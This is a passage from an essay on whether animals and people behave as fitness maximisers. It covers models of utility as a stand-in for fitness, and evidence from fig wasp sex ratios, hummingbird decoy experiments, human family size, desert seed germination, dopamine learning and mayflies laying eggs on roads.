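Read literally, this seems wrong. A programmer could easily write a simulated animal that looks up the three meals in the table and takes those that raise its expected number of offspring. A man could also decide to have as many children as he can, and so read about fertility, give up smoking and donate sperm to every clinic that will accept him. He would still get hungry and tired, but he could have this goal despite that, just as a hungry, tired chess player can have the goal of winning a tournament.

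The man could also change some of his other desires to suit the goal. The philosopher Kim Sterelny notes in *From fitness to utility* that people have preferences about their own preferences, such as a wish not to want chocolate. Sterelny gave up sugar in his tea and coffee for his health, and no longer wants it.

This man is not a counterexample to the claim that selection never built a mechanism with fitness as its goal, since he got the idea from somewhere else. But if his brain is a computational system, a computational system can have that goal. Tooby and Cosmides could reply that he could never work out which of his possible lives would produce the most children. That is surely true, but people can have a goal without knowing the best way to reach it.

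A more plausible claim is that a fitness goal would have been too demanding for selection to build, because it is of little use without a great deal of knowledge. Samuelson and Swinkels observe that basic grammar can be described in a couple of dozen pages, but a summary of what is known about nutrition would take thousands, and would probably still guide people less well than their tastes do. Extra brainpower would also use a lot of energy, and larger heads make childbirth more dangerous. By contrast, a mutation that makes carrots taste slightly better can spread without anyone knowing what carrots do for the body.

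Even an animal that could easily represent fitness as a goal would also have learned little from pursuing it, because the results come late and in small numbers, as with options A and B. Inclusive fitness is even harder to learn from, because the animal would have to know how many young its relatives would have had without its help, and some of the results would come after its death.

Both problems shrink as knowledge accumulates. The man who wants children can read studies of thousands of other people, so he doesn't have to learn from his own few children. On Samuelson and Swinkels' account, the better he understands the world, the better the fitness goal should serve him compared with his inherited tastes. Tooby and Cosmides' view of the evolved mind requires only that selection didn't build this goal, not that it couldn't have. The resources the goal would need and the poor feedback available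 are good reasons to expect that selection didn't build it.

The economists' models don't quite predict that animals would have no desire for offspring as such. In Rayo and Robson's formula, the animal wants offspring as well as food, and in Samuelson and Swinkels' model, it wants to succeed as well as to eat. If most animals lack a desire for offspring, something else has to explain why.

### When wants and fitness come apart

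Schulz (2014), in *Niche construction, adaptive preferences, and the differences between fitness and utility*, gives three conditions under which maximising utility leads to the same outcome as natural selection. The first is that utility and fitness rank the options in the same order. The second is that a series of small improvements reaches the same option as a search through all of them, since selection proceeds by small steps while an economic agent is supposed to pick the best option outright. The third is that if preferences change, utility before and after the change can be compared.

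The third condition is the least obvious. Prairie dogs that dig tunnels suffer less from extremes of temperature, and a biologist can compare their fitness with and without tunnels because fitness is about numbers of offspring in both cases. But if someone wants a new car and learns to love her old one instead, we can't use von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory to work out whether this satisfies her more than buying the new car would have. The zero point and unit of a utility scale are arbitrary, and she has one scale before the change and another after it. A measure of pleasure might connect the two scales, but preferences can also express moral commitments or anything else a person cares about. Schulz concludes that utility is a wider notion than fitness, which is always about reproduction.

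How often people's desires match fitness is a factual question. Sterelny thinks the match was fairly good in small traditional societies and has become much worse in large ones. Women among the !Kung, foragers in southern Africa, want well-fed, well-behaved children. They don't plan to maximise their number of surviving grandchildren, but those who raise such children tend to have higher fitness.

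Sterelny argues that the way people acquire their values helped to maintain this match. In small societies, children learn most of their values from their parents and from people much like them, so a value that leads its holders to have few children reaches few people in the next generation. Groups with harmful customs may also have died out, though he acknowledges that the importance of such group selection is controversial. In mass societies, people learn far more of their values from outside the family, so a value can spread widely even if its holders have few children. Sterelny presents this as a hypothesis, and he supports it more with an account of how values are passed on than with records of births.

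He also thinks that nothing within a single lifetime reliably corrects the problem. A hunter who is wrong about where the animals are will come home hungry, and can learn from it. But someone whose goals reduce their fitness may achieve them all and see nothing wrong. The philosopher Don Ross, however, thinks that selection eventually weeds out such values.

The values that Sterelny describes have changed, in some cases within a few decades. The ice cream case is somewhat different, because the human taste for sugar has stayed much the same while the supply of sugar has changed.

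### What would an internal stand-in measure?

Tyler suggested that happiness might be an animal's way of representing its expected fitness. In a 1987 passage quoted by Schulz, Cooper similarly described utilities as "internal constructs that tend to track fitness". The principal-agent model gives this idea some support, because it explains why an animal might have a stand-in for fitness and why pursuing it would usually have promoted fitness. Robson and Robalino's version fits the idea best, because the animal in their model inherits a function that scores diets by the rate at which they tend to produce offspring, and the animal needn't know what the score measures.

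In Samuelson and Swinkels' version, however, the pleasure of eating only compensates for the animal's underestimate of how much a meal improves its fitness. The food-lover in the example gets the same 0.3 of pleasure from every meal, though the safe meal adds 0.3 to its chance of breeding and the dangerous one takes away 0.2. The animal's estimate rises and falls with the real change, but its pleasure doesn't. We therefore can't infer how much something contributed to our ancestors' fitness from how much we enjoy it.

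There may also be more than one stand-in for fitness. In *The evolution of decision and experienced utility* (2011), Robson and Samuelson start from psychologists' reports that the values people use to choose between options routinely exceed the satisfaction they later get. They argue that selection may have favoured this gap. If so, the happiness people feel isn't quite what their choices maximise.

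It is also hard to tell from behaviour whether an animal desires a stand-in for fitness or has a mistaken expectation about fitness. An animal might eat whenever 0.3 + δ is more than 0, where δ is how much its evidence suggests the meal would improve its chances. It might do this because it likes food, or because it is indifferent to food but believes that every meal improves its chances by 0.3 more than its evidence suggests. Either way, it would make the same choices. Tyler would presumably describe people who overeat sugar in the second way, and his opponents in the first. New information might distinguish the two, since it should correct an estimate but not change a liking. Ice cream still tastes good to people who know about nutrition, which seems to favour the first description.

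## How well does the maximising model predict what animals and people do?

Biologists can test the as-if claim by comparing an animal's behaviour with what a maximiser would do, without knowing what goes on inside the animal. To keep the claim from being empty, they have to specify the animal's options, its constraints (such as time, energy and information) and the measure of fitness before they look at the behaviour.

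Levin and Grafen point out that such tests don't require much genetics, because biologists usually assume that if a better behaviour were possible, a gene for it would have turned up and spread. Offspring are often hard to count, so many studies use a proxy, such as the energy an animal gains per minute. If the prediction fails, the animal may not be maximising, or the proxy may be poor.

### Sons and daughters in a fig

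Some of the best evidence for the model comes from wasps that lay their eggs inside figs. The females that lay eggs in a fig are called its foundresses. Their sons mate inside the fig, and the mated daughters then leave to find other figs. A mother can control the sex of her young because unfertilised eggs become sons and fertilised eggs become daughters.

A lone foundress's sons can mate only with their sisters. She does best with just enough sons to fertilise her daughters, because any more would compete with their brothers for the same mates. If there are other foundresses, her sons can also mate with the other females' daughters, so extra sons are worth more. W. D. Hamilton called this local mate competition, and in 1967 he calculated the proportion of sons that no alternative could beat.

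Suppose *n* unrelated foundresses lay equal numbers of eggs. One of them makes a fraction *s* of her eggs sons, and each of the others makes a fraction *t*. Her success through daughters is proportional to 1 − *s*. Her success through sons is their share of all the males, multiplied by the number of females available:

*s* / [*s* + (*n* − 1)*t*] × [(1 − *s*) + (*n* − 1)(1 − *t*)].

The value of *t* at which she can't do better by choosing a different *s* is

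(*n* − 1) / 2*n*.

Inbreeding lowers this slightly, because an inbred wasp is more closely related to her daughters than to her sons. If every fig has the same number of foundresses, Hamilton's later formula, (*n* − 1)(2*n* − 1) / *n*(4*n* − 1), takes this into account. *Interference Competition and High Temperatures Reduce the Virulence of Fig Wasps* gives typical observed values to compare with the two formulas:

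| Foundresses | Predicted sons, simple formula | Predicted sons, with inbreeding | Observed sons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Just enough to mate | Just enough to mate | About 10% |
| 2 | 25% | 21% | 25% |
| 4 | 37.5% | 35% | 40% |
| Very many | 50% | 50% | About 50% |

The match is close, though not perfect, for a formula with nothing left to adjust once someone has counted the foundresses. Exact predictions also depend on how much brood sizes vary and how inbred the wasps are. Similar results come from other organisms, and *Genomics of sex allocation in the parasitoid wasp Nasonia vitripennis* calls sex allocation one of the most successful areas of evolutionary biology. *Nasonia* lays its eggs on fly pupae. Its males can't fly, so they compete for females where they hatched, much as fig wasps do.

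The mechanism may be much simpler than the formula. There is evidence that fig wasps lay most of their sons early, and that each female lays fewer eggs when she shares a fig. Suppose every foundress lays ten sons and then only daughters. If she lays 100 eggs when alone, 40 when two foundresses share the fig and 25 when four do, her proportion of sons will be 10, 25 and 40 per cent. She needn't count her rivals or represent anything about grandchildren. If she followed this rule, an experimenter who removed a lone foundress after 25 eggs would find 40 per cent sons, which is far too many for a female without rivals.

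A prediction can also fail for reasons unrelated to the mother's strategy. Holditch, Ochoa and colleagues (2022), in *Sperm Limitation Produces Male Biased Offspring Sex Ratios in the Wasp*, studied *Nasonia* females that were short of sperm. A mother without enough sperm can't fertilise all the eggs that would have become daughters, so she has more sons whether or not this increases her fitness.

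Wasps of the genus *Sclerodermus* are a more serious problem for the model. Several females often breed together, and the theory predicts that they should produce a larger share of sons as their number grows, but their broods stay overwhelmingly female. Lehtonen, Malabusini and colleagues (2023), in *Individual- and group-level sex ratios under local mate competition*, propose that a few dominant females produce most of the sons and suppress those of the others. This could well be right, since it started from an observation that some females dominate male production. But it explains ratios that were already known, as does part of Gardner and Hardy's *Adjustment of sex allocation to co‐foundress number and kinship* (2020). They worked out how mothers should respond to breeding alongside sisters or strangers after experiments had shown that some wasps do respond. A new model is better supported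 if it also predicts ratios that nobody has measured yet.

### Gambling on food

The model has done less well at predicting choices about risky food. According to what behavioural ecologists call the "energy-budget rule", a small bird should gamble on food only if the safe option would leave it to starve overnight. In 1990, Thomas Caraco and colleagues tested this by changing the temperature around yellow-eyed juncos, small North American birds that burn more energy in the cold. At 19 °C the juncos preferred a constant reward, and at 1 °C they preferred a variable one with the same average, as the rule predicts.

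Later work has given the rule less support. Most studies haven't found the switch, as Autzen reported. Bacon, Hurly and Healy (2010), in *Both the past and the present affect risk-sensitive decisions*, accept that there is substantial evidence that an animal's energy budget affects its preference, but they investigated whether earlier experience matters too. They also note that the rule predicts that an animal in a given state will always choose the same option, whereas in the vast majority of cases animals choose both, in varying proportions.

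The animals might be sampling the less attractive option in case it has improved, which would be sensible in the wild, where flowers refill and prey move. If so, the original model left out part of the problem, because a choice gives the animal up-to-date information as well as food. Bacon and colleagues mention another possibility, that animals simply visit food sources in proportion to how rewarding they find them.

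### A third kind of flower

An animal that ranks its options on one fixed scale shouldn't change its ranking of two of them because a third becomes available. Economists call a version of this requirement the independence of irrelevant alternatives. It differs from von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom, which concerns mixing gambles.

T. Andrew Hurly and M. D. Oseen found an apparent violation in 1999. They offered wild rufous hummingbirds artificial flowers whose nectar varied by different amounts. The birds preferred the less variable flower when there were two kinds, but the one with intermediate variability when there were three. Only four birds took both tests, but all four chose the intermediate flower more often when there were three kinds.

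Bateson, Healy and Hurly (2002), in *Irrational choices in hummingbird foraging behaviour*, followed this up with 16 wild males in Alberta. They drilled 18 wells in a plastic plate and marked each well with a coloured ring that showed what was in it:

| Flower | Nectar | Sugar | Estimated energy gain (joules per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 15 microlitres | 40% | 81.9 |
| Large | 45 microlitres | 30% | 92.0 |
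| Decoy | 10 microlitres | 35% | 59.5 |

The decoy is worse than the strong flower in both respects, but its nectar is more concentrated than the large flower's. In experiments where people choose between products such as beers or batteries, a decoy like this tends to make the option that beats it in both respects more attractive. Bateson and colleagues expected the decoy to push the birds towards the strong flower.

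Each bird chose between the strong and large flowers in one treatment, and among those two and the decoy in the other. The colours were new in each treatment, and half the birds had the decoy treatment first. Bateson and colleagues analysed the last 100 choices in each treatment. Without the decoy, the large flower got 59 per cent of the visits and the strong one 41 per cent. With it, the large flower got 54 per cent, the strong one 28 per cent and the decoy 17 per cent. If the decoy had taken visits from the other two in proportion to their original shares, the large flower would have fallen to 49 per cent and the strong one to 34 per cent. The decoy therefore shifted the birds' preference away from the strong flower, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

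The shift was statistically significant but small (*p* = 0.039). Seven birds visited one of the original flowers more often after the decoy was added, which should not happen if they valued the flowers on a fixed scale. But some of these increases were tiny. One bird's visits to the large flower rose from 61 to 62, which could easily be chance. As a group, the birds ranked the flowers by energy gain in both treatments, which fits the maximising model fairly well.

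Bateson and colleagues suggest that the birds may have paid attention only to volume, which differed much more among the flowers than sugar did. Judged by volume, the decoy resembles the strong flower and should take most of its visits from that flower. That fits the overall shift, though it doesn't explain why any flower should gain visits. A second experiment, reported in *Context-dependent foraging decisions in rufous hummingbirds* (Bateson, Healy and Hurly, 2003), produced results more like those for people. So the evidence that hummingbirds compare options with each other doesn't depend on one small and unexpected effect.

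An extra option can also change the animal's state, and *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* argues that the value of food depends on that state. A bird that has wasted visits on poor flowers may be hungrier, and a hungry bird may reasonably value volume and sugar differently from a well-fed one. Its preferences could then seem to change even though it follows one consistent rule.

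Results from other animals are mixed. Honeybees and grey jays sometimes prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which violates transitivity. *Principles of Economic Rationality in Mice* found no such violations when mice chose between rewards of different sizes or probabilities. Nematode worms choose between bacterial foods as if they were maximising utility, according to *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods*. But *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* reports that the worms' preferences among three odours reliably violate transitivity at a particular combination of doses.

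Consistent choices alone are weak evidence that animals maximise fitness, so *Mate choice in fruit flies is rational and adaptive* (Arbuthnott, Fedina and colleagues, 2017) offers a better test than most. Male flies ranked females from ten inbred strains in a consistent order, and the males' preferences led to more offspring.

### An optimal forager that goes round in a circle

McNamara, Trimmer and Houston argue in *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour* (2014) that an animal that maximises its long-term energy intake can violate both transitivity and the independence of irrelevant alternatives. According to a University of Bristol summary, *Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection*, the argument assumes that the options available now indicate which ones are likely to be available soon, and that some options take longer to handle than others.

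In the full model, each kind of food can disappear or come back with some probability. Huneman and Martens, in *The behavioural ecology of irrational behaviours* (2017), give a simpler version, which we can illustrate with a shorebird. A crab supplies 20 units of energy and takes 20 minutes to eat. A shrimp supplies 18 units in 10 minutes, and a mussel 8 in 5. Crabs and shrimps escape within a minute if the bird doesn't take them. Mussels, if there are any, are plentiful and stay where they are. No new food will appear in the next 20 minutes.

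| On offer | Best plan | Energy in 20 minutes | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crab, mussels | Four mussels | 32 | Crab: 20 |
| Mussels, shrimp | Shrimp, then two mussels | 34 | Four mussels: 32 |
| Shrimp, crab | Crab | 20 | Shrimp, then nothing: 18 |
| All three | Shrimp, then two mussels | 34 | Four mussels: 32 |

If we look only at its first choices, the bird takes mussels over crab, shrimp over mussels, and crab over shrimp. Adding mussels to the choice between crab and shrimp also makes it take the shrimp first instead of the crab.

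This happens because mussels make the bird's time valuable. While mussels are available, the bird could gain 1.6 units a minute by eating them, so it gives up that much for every minute it spends on something else. Compared with eating mussels, the crab is then worth 20 − (20 × 1.6) = −12 units, and the shrimp is worth 18 − (10 × 1.6) = 2. Without mussels, the bird in this example has no other use for its time, so the crab is the better choice, at 20 units to the shrimp's 18. If the bird could learn nothing about the future from its current options, its time would always be worth the same amount, and the circle would disappear.

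Huneman and Martens reply that the bird is consistent, because it cares about the whole 20 minutes and always ranks 34 units above 32, 32 above 20, and 20 above 18. They compare its choices with an example from the economist Amartya Sen, in which someone accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea but declines it after being offered cocaine as well. The second offer reveals something about the host, so tea with him is no longer the same outcome.

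The model already measures outcomes as energy over time, so nobody chose that description to explain an awkward result. This matters because redescribing outcomes can make almost any theory fit the evidence. Both sides can be right. The bird maximises energy consistently, but a biologist who treats "shrimp" and "crab" as the outcomes will wrongly call it irrational.

This doesn't show that hummingbirds shift their preferences for the same reason. They might, since large flowers take longer to drink from and a plate with poor flowers might indicate a poor area. Experimenters could check by making the decoy's presence a good guide to future food for some birds and useless for others. If the explanation is right, then once both groups have had enough experience, the first should respond to the decoy much more than the second.

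### Would fewer children mean more descendants?

Tyler reasonably suggests that small families can do better by giving each child more. Plants and animals face the same trade-off between how many offspring they have and how much each one gets. In *When not to have another baby*, Mace notes that a creature that always bred at the maximum rate wouldn't succeed in the real world.

But the benefit has to be large. Parents whose two children have two children each end up with four grandchildren, the same number as parents whose four children have one each. Someone who has half as many children therefore needs twice as many grandchildren per child to match the total. Where many children die young, better care could achieve much of that by keeping more of them alive. In a rich country, nearly all children survive anyway, so children from smaller families would have to grow up to have much larger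 families themselves.

Evidence suggests that the trade-off once mattered. *When fecundity does not equal fitness* used church registers to follow three generations of Finns in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, before modern healthcare. In poor, landless families, each extra child added less to the mother's fitness than the last, because a smaller share of the children in large families survived and had children of their own. Landowning families didn't show the same diminishing returns.

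In 1995, the anthropologist Hillard Kaplan and colleagues tested whether small families maximise fitness in modern conditions, using a sample of 7,107 men in Albuquerque, New Mexico. They predicted that, if so, men with a moderate number of children would have the most grandchildren. The children of men with larger families did have less education and lower incomes, but they didn't have fewer children of their own. As a result, the men with the largest families had the most grandchildren, though the most common number of children was two.

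Counting only as far as grandchildren might miss an advantage that could build up over generations. Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012), in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, followed the descendants of about 14,000 people born in Sweden between 1915 and 1929. Having fewer children predicted greater social and economic success for descendants across four generations, particularly in families that were already well off, but it didn't predict that those descendants would reproduce more. The Royal Society's summary of the study, *Small family size increases the wealth of descendants but reduces evolutionary success* (2012), reports that people with small families ended up with fewer descendants.

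These studies count strongly against Tyler's suggestion, but they are limited because both compare different people, and nobody assigned them their family sizes. Suppose healthy couples can easily raise five children and sick couples can manage only two. The healthy couples will have more grandchildren, but that doesn't mean the sick ones should have had five. The Swedish study takes social position into account, which helps but can't remove every such difference.

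A defender might also say that four generations are too few. If wealth protects families during rare disasters, such as famines, a rich family with few members could outlast a poor one with many. Because members of a lineage share these risks, its average growth in good times can be a misleading guide to its long-term survival. *The Reproductive Ecology of Industrial Societies, Part I* records that theorists including James Boone and Karen Kessler have examined whether low fertility might be beneficial in the long run. Data from twentieth-century Sweden can't rule this out, because the country had no such disaster then. But the defender still has to say how often disasters strike and how much wealth helps.

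Later work has mostly added detail. In *Sibling Configuration Predicts Individual and Descendant Socioeconomic Success*, Lawson, Makoli and Goodman (2013) returned to the Swedish families and asked whether the disadvantages of having many siblings depend on the siblings' sex and age. This concerns the economic side of the trade-off, which was never much in doubt. A 2025 review, *Ultimate Context of the Termination of Parental Investment*, still presents two views: that parents limit their families to maximise their children's long-term success, and that larger families with less for each child may do better. Given the evidence from Albuquerque and Sweden, the second seems much more likely for rich countries today.

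### Contraception and the price of a child

If people limit their families for some reason other than leaving more descendants, perhaps the simplest explanation is that selection never had to give them a strong wish for a particular number of children. People who wanted sex and cared for the babies that resulted would have left descendants without such a wish. Contraception lets people have sex without having babies, so those desires no longer produce descendants as they once did. *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* calls this "adaptive lag" and lists it among several evolutionary explanations.

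Modern contraception probably doesn't fully explain the fall in birth rates. Birth rates fell in much of Europe before modern contraceptives were available, so many couples must have wanted smaller families enough to limit them by less convenient means. Kaplan, Lancaster and colleagues (2002), in *An Evolutionary Approach to Below Replacement Fertility*, put more weight on economic changes. As wages came to depend on education, parents had reason to spend more on each child. Fewer children died, so less of this spending was lost, and parents had more goods to buy for themselves. As women's work became better paid, women also gave up more income when they spent time on childcare.

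On this account, people still respond to advantages and disadvantages in ways that may have suited their ancestors. A forager who got more food could turn it into more surviving children, but parents today can keep turning money into schooling with no obvious stopping point. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that people therefore have fewer children and more wealth than would maximise fitness. They also acknowledge that they did some of their analyses, including those of the Albuquerque men, before forming the hypotheses, so those analyses aren't definitive tests of the economic explanation. This matters less for the failed prediction about grandchildren, which the 1995 study was designed to test.

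### Does familiarity explain the difference?

An obvious explanation for these results is that fig wasps face a problem their ancestors faced, while people with contraceptives and pension plans don't. Houston, McNamara and Steer (2007) make the general point in *Do we expect natural selection to produce rational behaviour?* that several rules may work equally well in the environment where they evolved, but some may work very badly in a new one, such as a laboratory.

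Vasconcelos, Monteiro and Kacelnik (2015), in *Irrational choice and the value of information*, let starlings choose between options with different chances of food. With one option, the birds learned straight away whether food was coming, though they still had to wait and couldn't change the outcome. They preferred that option even when it gave food less often.

This preference would make sense for a hunter that could give up a chase. Suppose finding prey takes one minute and chasing it takes ten. One kind of prey is caught half the time but gives no early sign of whether it will escape. The other is caught only a fifth of the time, but the hunter can tell at once when a chase will fail. Ten attempts at the first kind take 110 minutes and bring five meals, or one every 22 minutes. Ten attempts at the second take only 30 minutes, because the hunter abandons eight of them, and bring two meals,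 or one every 15 minutes. In the experiment, the birds had to sit through all ten "chases", so the same preference left them with less food.

Vasconcelos and colleagues also tested their evolutionary explanation. If the preference comes from the value of giving up early, it should disappear when the information arrives too late to save any time. They found that information given just before the outcome did not produce the preference.

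Fig wasps allow a more direct test of familiarity, because some species often share figs and others rarely do. In 1987, Edward Allen Herre compared species in Panama and found that wasps adjusted their sex ratios more accurately if their species more often encountered varying numbers of foundresses (egg-laying females) in a fig. All of these wasps were in their natural surroundings, so the differences in accuracy depended on how often selection had acted on the particular situation.

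Familiarity doesn't fully explain where the model succeeds or fails. *Sclerodermus* females normally breed in groups, yet the original theory still gets their sex ratios wrong. Huneman and Martens mention a proposal that hummingbirds mishandle three options because their ancestors only chose between two. That is hard to believe, because hummingbirds feed in meadows full of flowers, although the coloured rings on a plastic plate used to test them are certainly new to them.

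The size of the stakes may matter as well. A lone fig wasp that made half her eggs sons would lose nearly half her potential daughters, so selection against her would be strong. The hummingbirds lost much less through their mistakes. Their estimated energy rates, averaged over their visits, suggest that they fell short of the most they could have gained by roughly 5 per cent without the decoy and 9 per cent with it, and some of that loss may have come from checking which flowers were best. Biologists rarely know how many offspring animals lose through such mistakes. A 2025 study of capuchin monkeys, *Factors Modulating the Occurrence of the Selective-Value Effect in Tufted Capuchin Monkeys*, leaves open whether the monkeys' biases occur in the wild and how far they affect fitness.

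## In what sense can an instinct expect something?

Tyler would probably say that starlings that do badly in an experiment, or people who overeat sugar, have mistaken expectations. Whether this explains anything depends on what "expectation" means. It can mean a biologist's forecast about an organism, a regularity of past environments that selection has built into a fixed response, a prediction that an animal learns from experience, or a forecast that an animal makes from an internal model of what its actions will do.

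The biologist's forecast, such as the wildebeest's 1.4 expected calves, is the simplest kind of expectation. We would test it by counting the calves of many similar wildebeest. If the average turned out to be 0.9, the biologist, not the wildebeest, would have made a mistake.

### Seeds that wait

In the Sonoran Desert of North America, some of an annual plant's seeds germinate each year and the rest stay dormant in the soil. This is bet-hedging, since a plant whose seeds all germinated at once could lose them all in one drought. The best fraction to germinate depends on how often droughts come, so we might say that the plant expects them at a certain rate.

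Cuello, Gremer and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting evolutionarily stable strategies from functional responses of Sonoran Desert annuals*, tried to predict this fraction for ten species, using 30 years of records. When a species is rare, its long-run growth rate is the average over many years of

log[*g* × *K* × *s*(new) + (1 − *g*) × *s*(old)].

Here *g* is the fraction of seeds that germinate and *K* is the number of new seeds produced by each seed that germinates, which depends on the year's rain. The chance of surviving until the next year is *s*(new) for a fresh seed and *s*(old) for a dormant one. Competition lowers *K* when many seeds germinate, so Cuello and colleagues looked for the value of *g* at which no rare variant with a different *g* could spread.

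Their predictions explained 69 per cent of the variation in germination among the species. Species whose dormant seeds survive well germinate a smaller share of their seeds, because they lose fewer by waiting. In a typical year, about 27 per cent of dormant seeds survive in one of the species and 83 per cent in another. Species that can reproduce even in dry years germinate a larger share.

But the predicted fractions were usually too high. Cuello and colleagues suggest that their model left out dangers such as disease and seed-eating animals, or that 30 years of rainfall didn't capture the conditions in which the plants evolved. If the second explanation is right, the plants "expect" worse weather than the records show. A longer climate record might confirm this, but the low observed fractions alone can't, because disease would explain them just as well.

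The response is partly flexible. Gremer, Kimball and Venable, in *Within‐and among‐year germination in Sonoran Desert winter annuals*, distinguish spreading risk from "predictive germination", in which seeds time their emergence for good conditions, and note that plants can do both. *Ecological, (epi)genetic and physiological aspects of bet-hedging in angiosperms* describes models in which seeds differ in how much moisture and warmth they need, so more of them germinate after heavier rain. The built-in regularity can therefore be conditional, such as "after this much rain, a good season usually follows". But a seed that germinates just before a drought dies, so it can't adjust its response afterwards.

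A botanist could test for this kind of expectation by growing seeds from dry and wet regions under the same conditions. If evolutionary history has set their responses, the seeds from dry regions should germinate more cautiously, and their descendants should do the same for many generations under the new conditions.

### Predictions that experience corrects

Animals can also learn what to expect. Much of the research on this concerns dopamine, a chemical messenger released by certain neurons in the midbrain. Many neuroscientists think these neurons signal a reward prediction error, which Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, define as the difference between expected and experienced value. The usual formula comes from temporal difference learning, a method for training machines with rewards:

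δ = *r* + γ*V*(after) − *V*(before).

*V*(before) is the total reward the animal predicted a moment ago. Since then, it has received a reward *r* and now predicts further rewards of *V*(after). The number γ, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. The error δ is positive if things turned out better than predicted and negative if worse. The animal corrects its earlier prediction by adding αδ, where α is its learning rate.

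Suppose a light comes on and a mouse then gets a drop of juice worth 1. Let γ be 1 and α be 0.1. At first the light has a value of 0, so the juice produces an error of 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, and the light's value rises to 0.1. The next error is 0.9, and the value rises to 0.19. After many repetitions, the value is close to 1 and the juice produces almost no error. The light now produces an error of 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 when it comes on, because the mouse didn't know when that would happen. If the juice then fails to arrive, the error is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1.

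Dudhabhate and Costa say that the activity of dopamine neurons is strikingly similar to errors of this kind. *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* explains that comparing predictions at neighbouring moments lets the brain learn even before a reward arrives, which helps it connect events far apart in time.

Researchers still dispute this account. In *Learning to express reward prediction error-like dopaminergic activity requires plastic representations*, Cone, Clopath and Shouval (2024) argue that some of its predictions conflict with experiments. They also object that earlier versions gave the brain a fixed set of timing signals for each stimulus, which would be unworkable with many stimuli.

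*Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* challenges the more basic assumption that each reward corrects the same share of the remaining error. In the example above, this assumption puts the value of the light at 0.998 after 60 drops of juice, but at only 0.47 after six. In experiments on mice, however, the amount learned from each reward was proportional to the time between rewards. Six drops spread over an hour should then teach a mouse about as much as 60 drops in the same hour.

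The researchers explain this with a model in which the animal learns by looking back from a reward to what came before it. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* describes a model of this type, called ANCCR, in which dopamine signals that one event seems to cause another rather than that a prediction was wrong. If ANCCR is correct, a burst of dopamine isn't evidence that the brain has compared a prediction with an outcome. Mice still learn that the light means juice, though, so learned expectations exist whichever model is correct.

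To test for a learned expectation, researchers can change what follows the light and see whether the mouse's response changes with experience. In these experiments, the mouse learns to expect juice, which is very different from expecting descendants.

### Forecasts from a model

Deep Blue calculated what would follow from moves it hadn't made. An animal with an internal model of its actions could do something similar, and could change its behaviour without first trying the alternative.

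An experimenter can test whether a rat that has learned to press a lever for sugar water is forecasting the sugar water when it presses. Away from the lever, the experimenter gives the rat sugar water and then makes it ill. The rat then gets the lever back, but pressing no longer produces anything. If the rat was pressing because it forecast sugar water, it should press less from the start. If it had only acquired a habit of pressing, the illness should make little difference, because the illness never followed a press.

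To forecast fitness, an animal would have to change its behaviour on learning that an action no longer led to descendants, even if the action still felt just as good. People can do this at least sometimes, but there is little reason to think that mice can.

### Does a mayfly expect water?

Mayflies normally lay their eggs on water. For *Why Do Mayflies Lay Their Eggs en Masse on Dry Asphalt Roads?*, Kriska, Horváth and Andrikovics (1998) watched six species near a mountain creek outside Budapest. Many females laid their eggs on a dry road a few metres from the creek, in packets of 6,000 to 9,000, and none of those eggs survived.

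The researchers put sheets of different materials on the road and counted how many mayflies landed on a 10-centimetre square of each in half a minute. At the peak of one evening, 166 landed on shiny black plastic and none on shiny white plastic or aluminium foil. The black and white plastics were the same material and the sheets were equally warm, so smell and temperature couldn't explain the difference. Darkness couldn't explain it either, because matt black cloth was about as dark as the black plastic and attracted hardly any mayflies.

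The explanation seems to be polarisation. Light reflected from the surface of water vibrates mostly in the horizontal direction, and so does light reflected from smooth, dark materials:

| Surface | Degree of polarisation | Attraction for mayflies |
|---|---|---|
| Shiny black plastic | 55% | Very strong |
| Dry asphalt | 31% | Strong |
| Slightly shiny black cloth | 15% | Slight |
| Matt black cloth | 9% | Almost none |
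| Shiny white plastic | 8% | Almost none |
| Aluminium foil | 3% | Almost none |

When the researchers held the black plastic vertically, the mayflies ignored it. Later studies support the explanation. *Lamp-Lit Bridges as Dual Light-Traps for the Night-Swarming Mayfly, Ephoron virgo* found that horizontally polarised light over the Danube attracted five to ten times as many mayflies as unpolarised light. *Bioreplicated coatings for photovoltaic solar panels nearly eliminate light pollution* found that mayflies came to smooth black plastic but largely ignored a black surface textured like a rose petal, which polarises light only weakly.

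This behaviour fits well with the idea that a regularity is built into the instinct. In the past, a strongly polarising horizontal surface was nearly always water, so females that laid their eggs on such surfaces left offspring. The road can attract them more than the creek does, because ripples and light from below the surface weaken the creek's polarisation.

These mayflies show much less sign of a learned prediction. Some water insects leave soon after landing on an unsuitable surface, but Kriska and colleagues didn't see these mayflies do so. Females touched the asphalt several times and still laid their eggs on it. Kriska and colleagues suggest that the polarised light may be such a strong signal that it suppresses the insect's other senses. Learning might not help adult mayflies much, since they live only briefly. Nobody seems to have tested whether a mayfly forecasts what will happen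 to her eggs, but it would be surprising if she did.

If we say that the mayfly expects water, we should mean more than that she lays eggs wherever the light is strongly polarised. We might mean that an expectation of water guides several kinds of behaviour. There is some evidence for this, since the same surfaces also attract males, which touch them repeatedly, perhaps to drink. But separate rules for males and females could produce the same behaviour.

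A mayfly that expects water should also respond to signs of water other than polarised light. An experimenter could test this by offering mayflies wet and dry surfaces that polarise light equally, but only weakly, so that the polarisation doesn't overwhelm other cues. Just wetting the asphalt wouldn't work, because that raises the polarisation from 31 to about 51 per cent. If the mayflies preferred the wet surfaces, it would be more reasonable to say that they expect water. If wetness made no difference, saying so would do little more than restate the rule about light.

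### Different expectations, same behaviour

Even if an animal combines an expectation with a goal, we may be unable to work out either from its behaviour. Suppose fleeing always works but reduces an animal's fitness by 1 unit, while capture reduces it by 100. An animal with accurate estimates flees when the probability of capture exceeds 1 per cent, because the expected loss from staying is then more than 1 unit.

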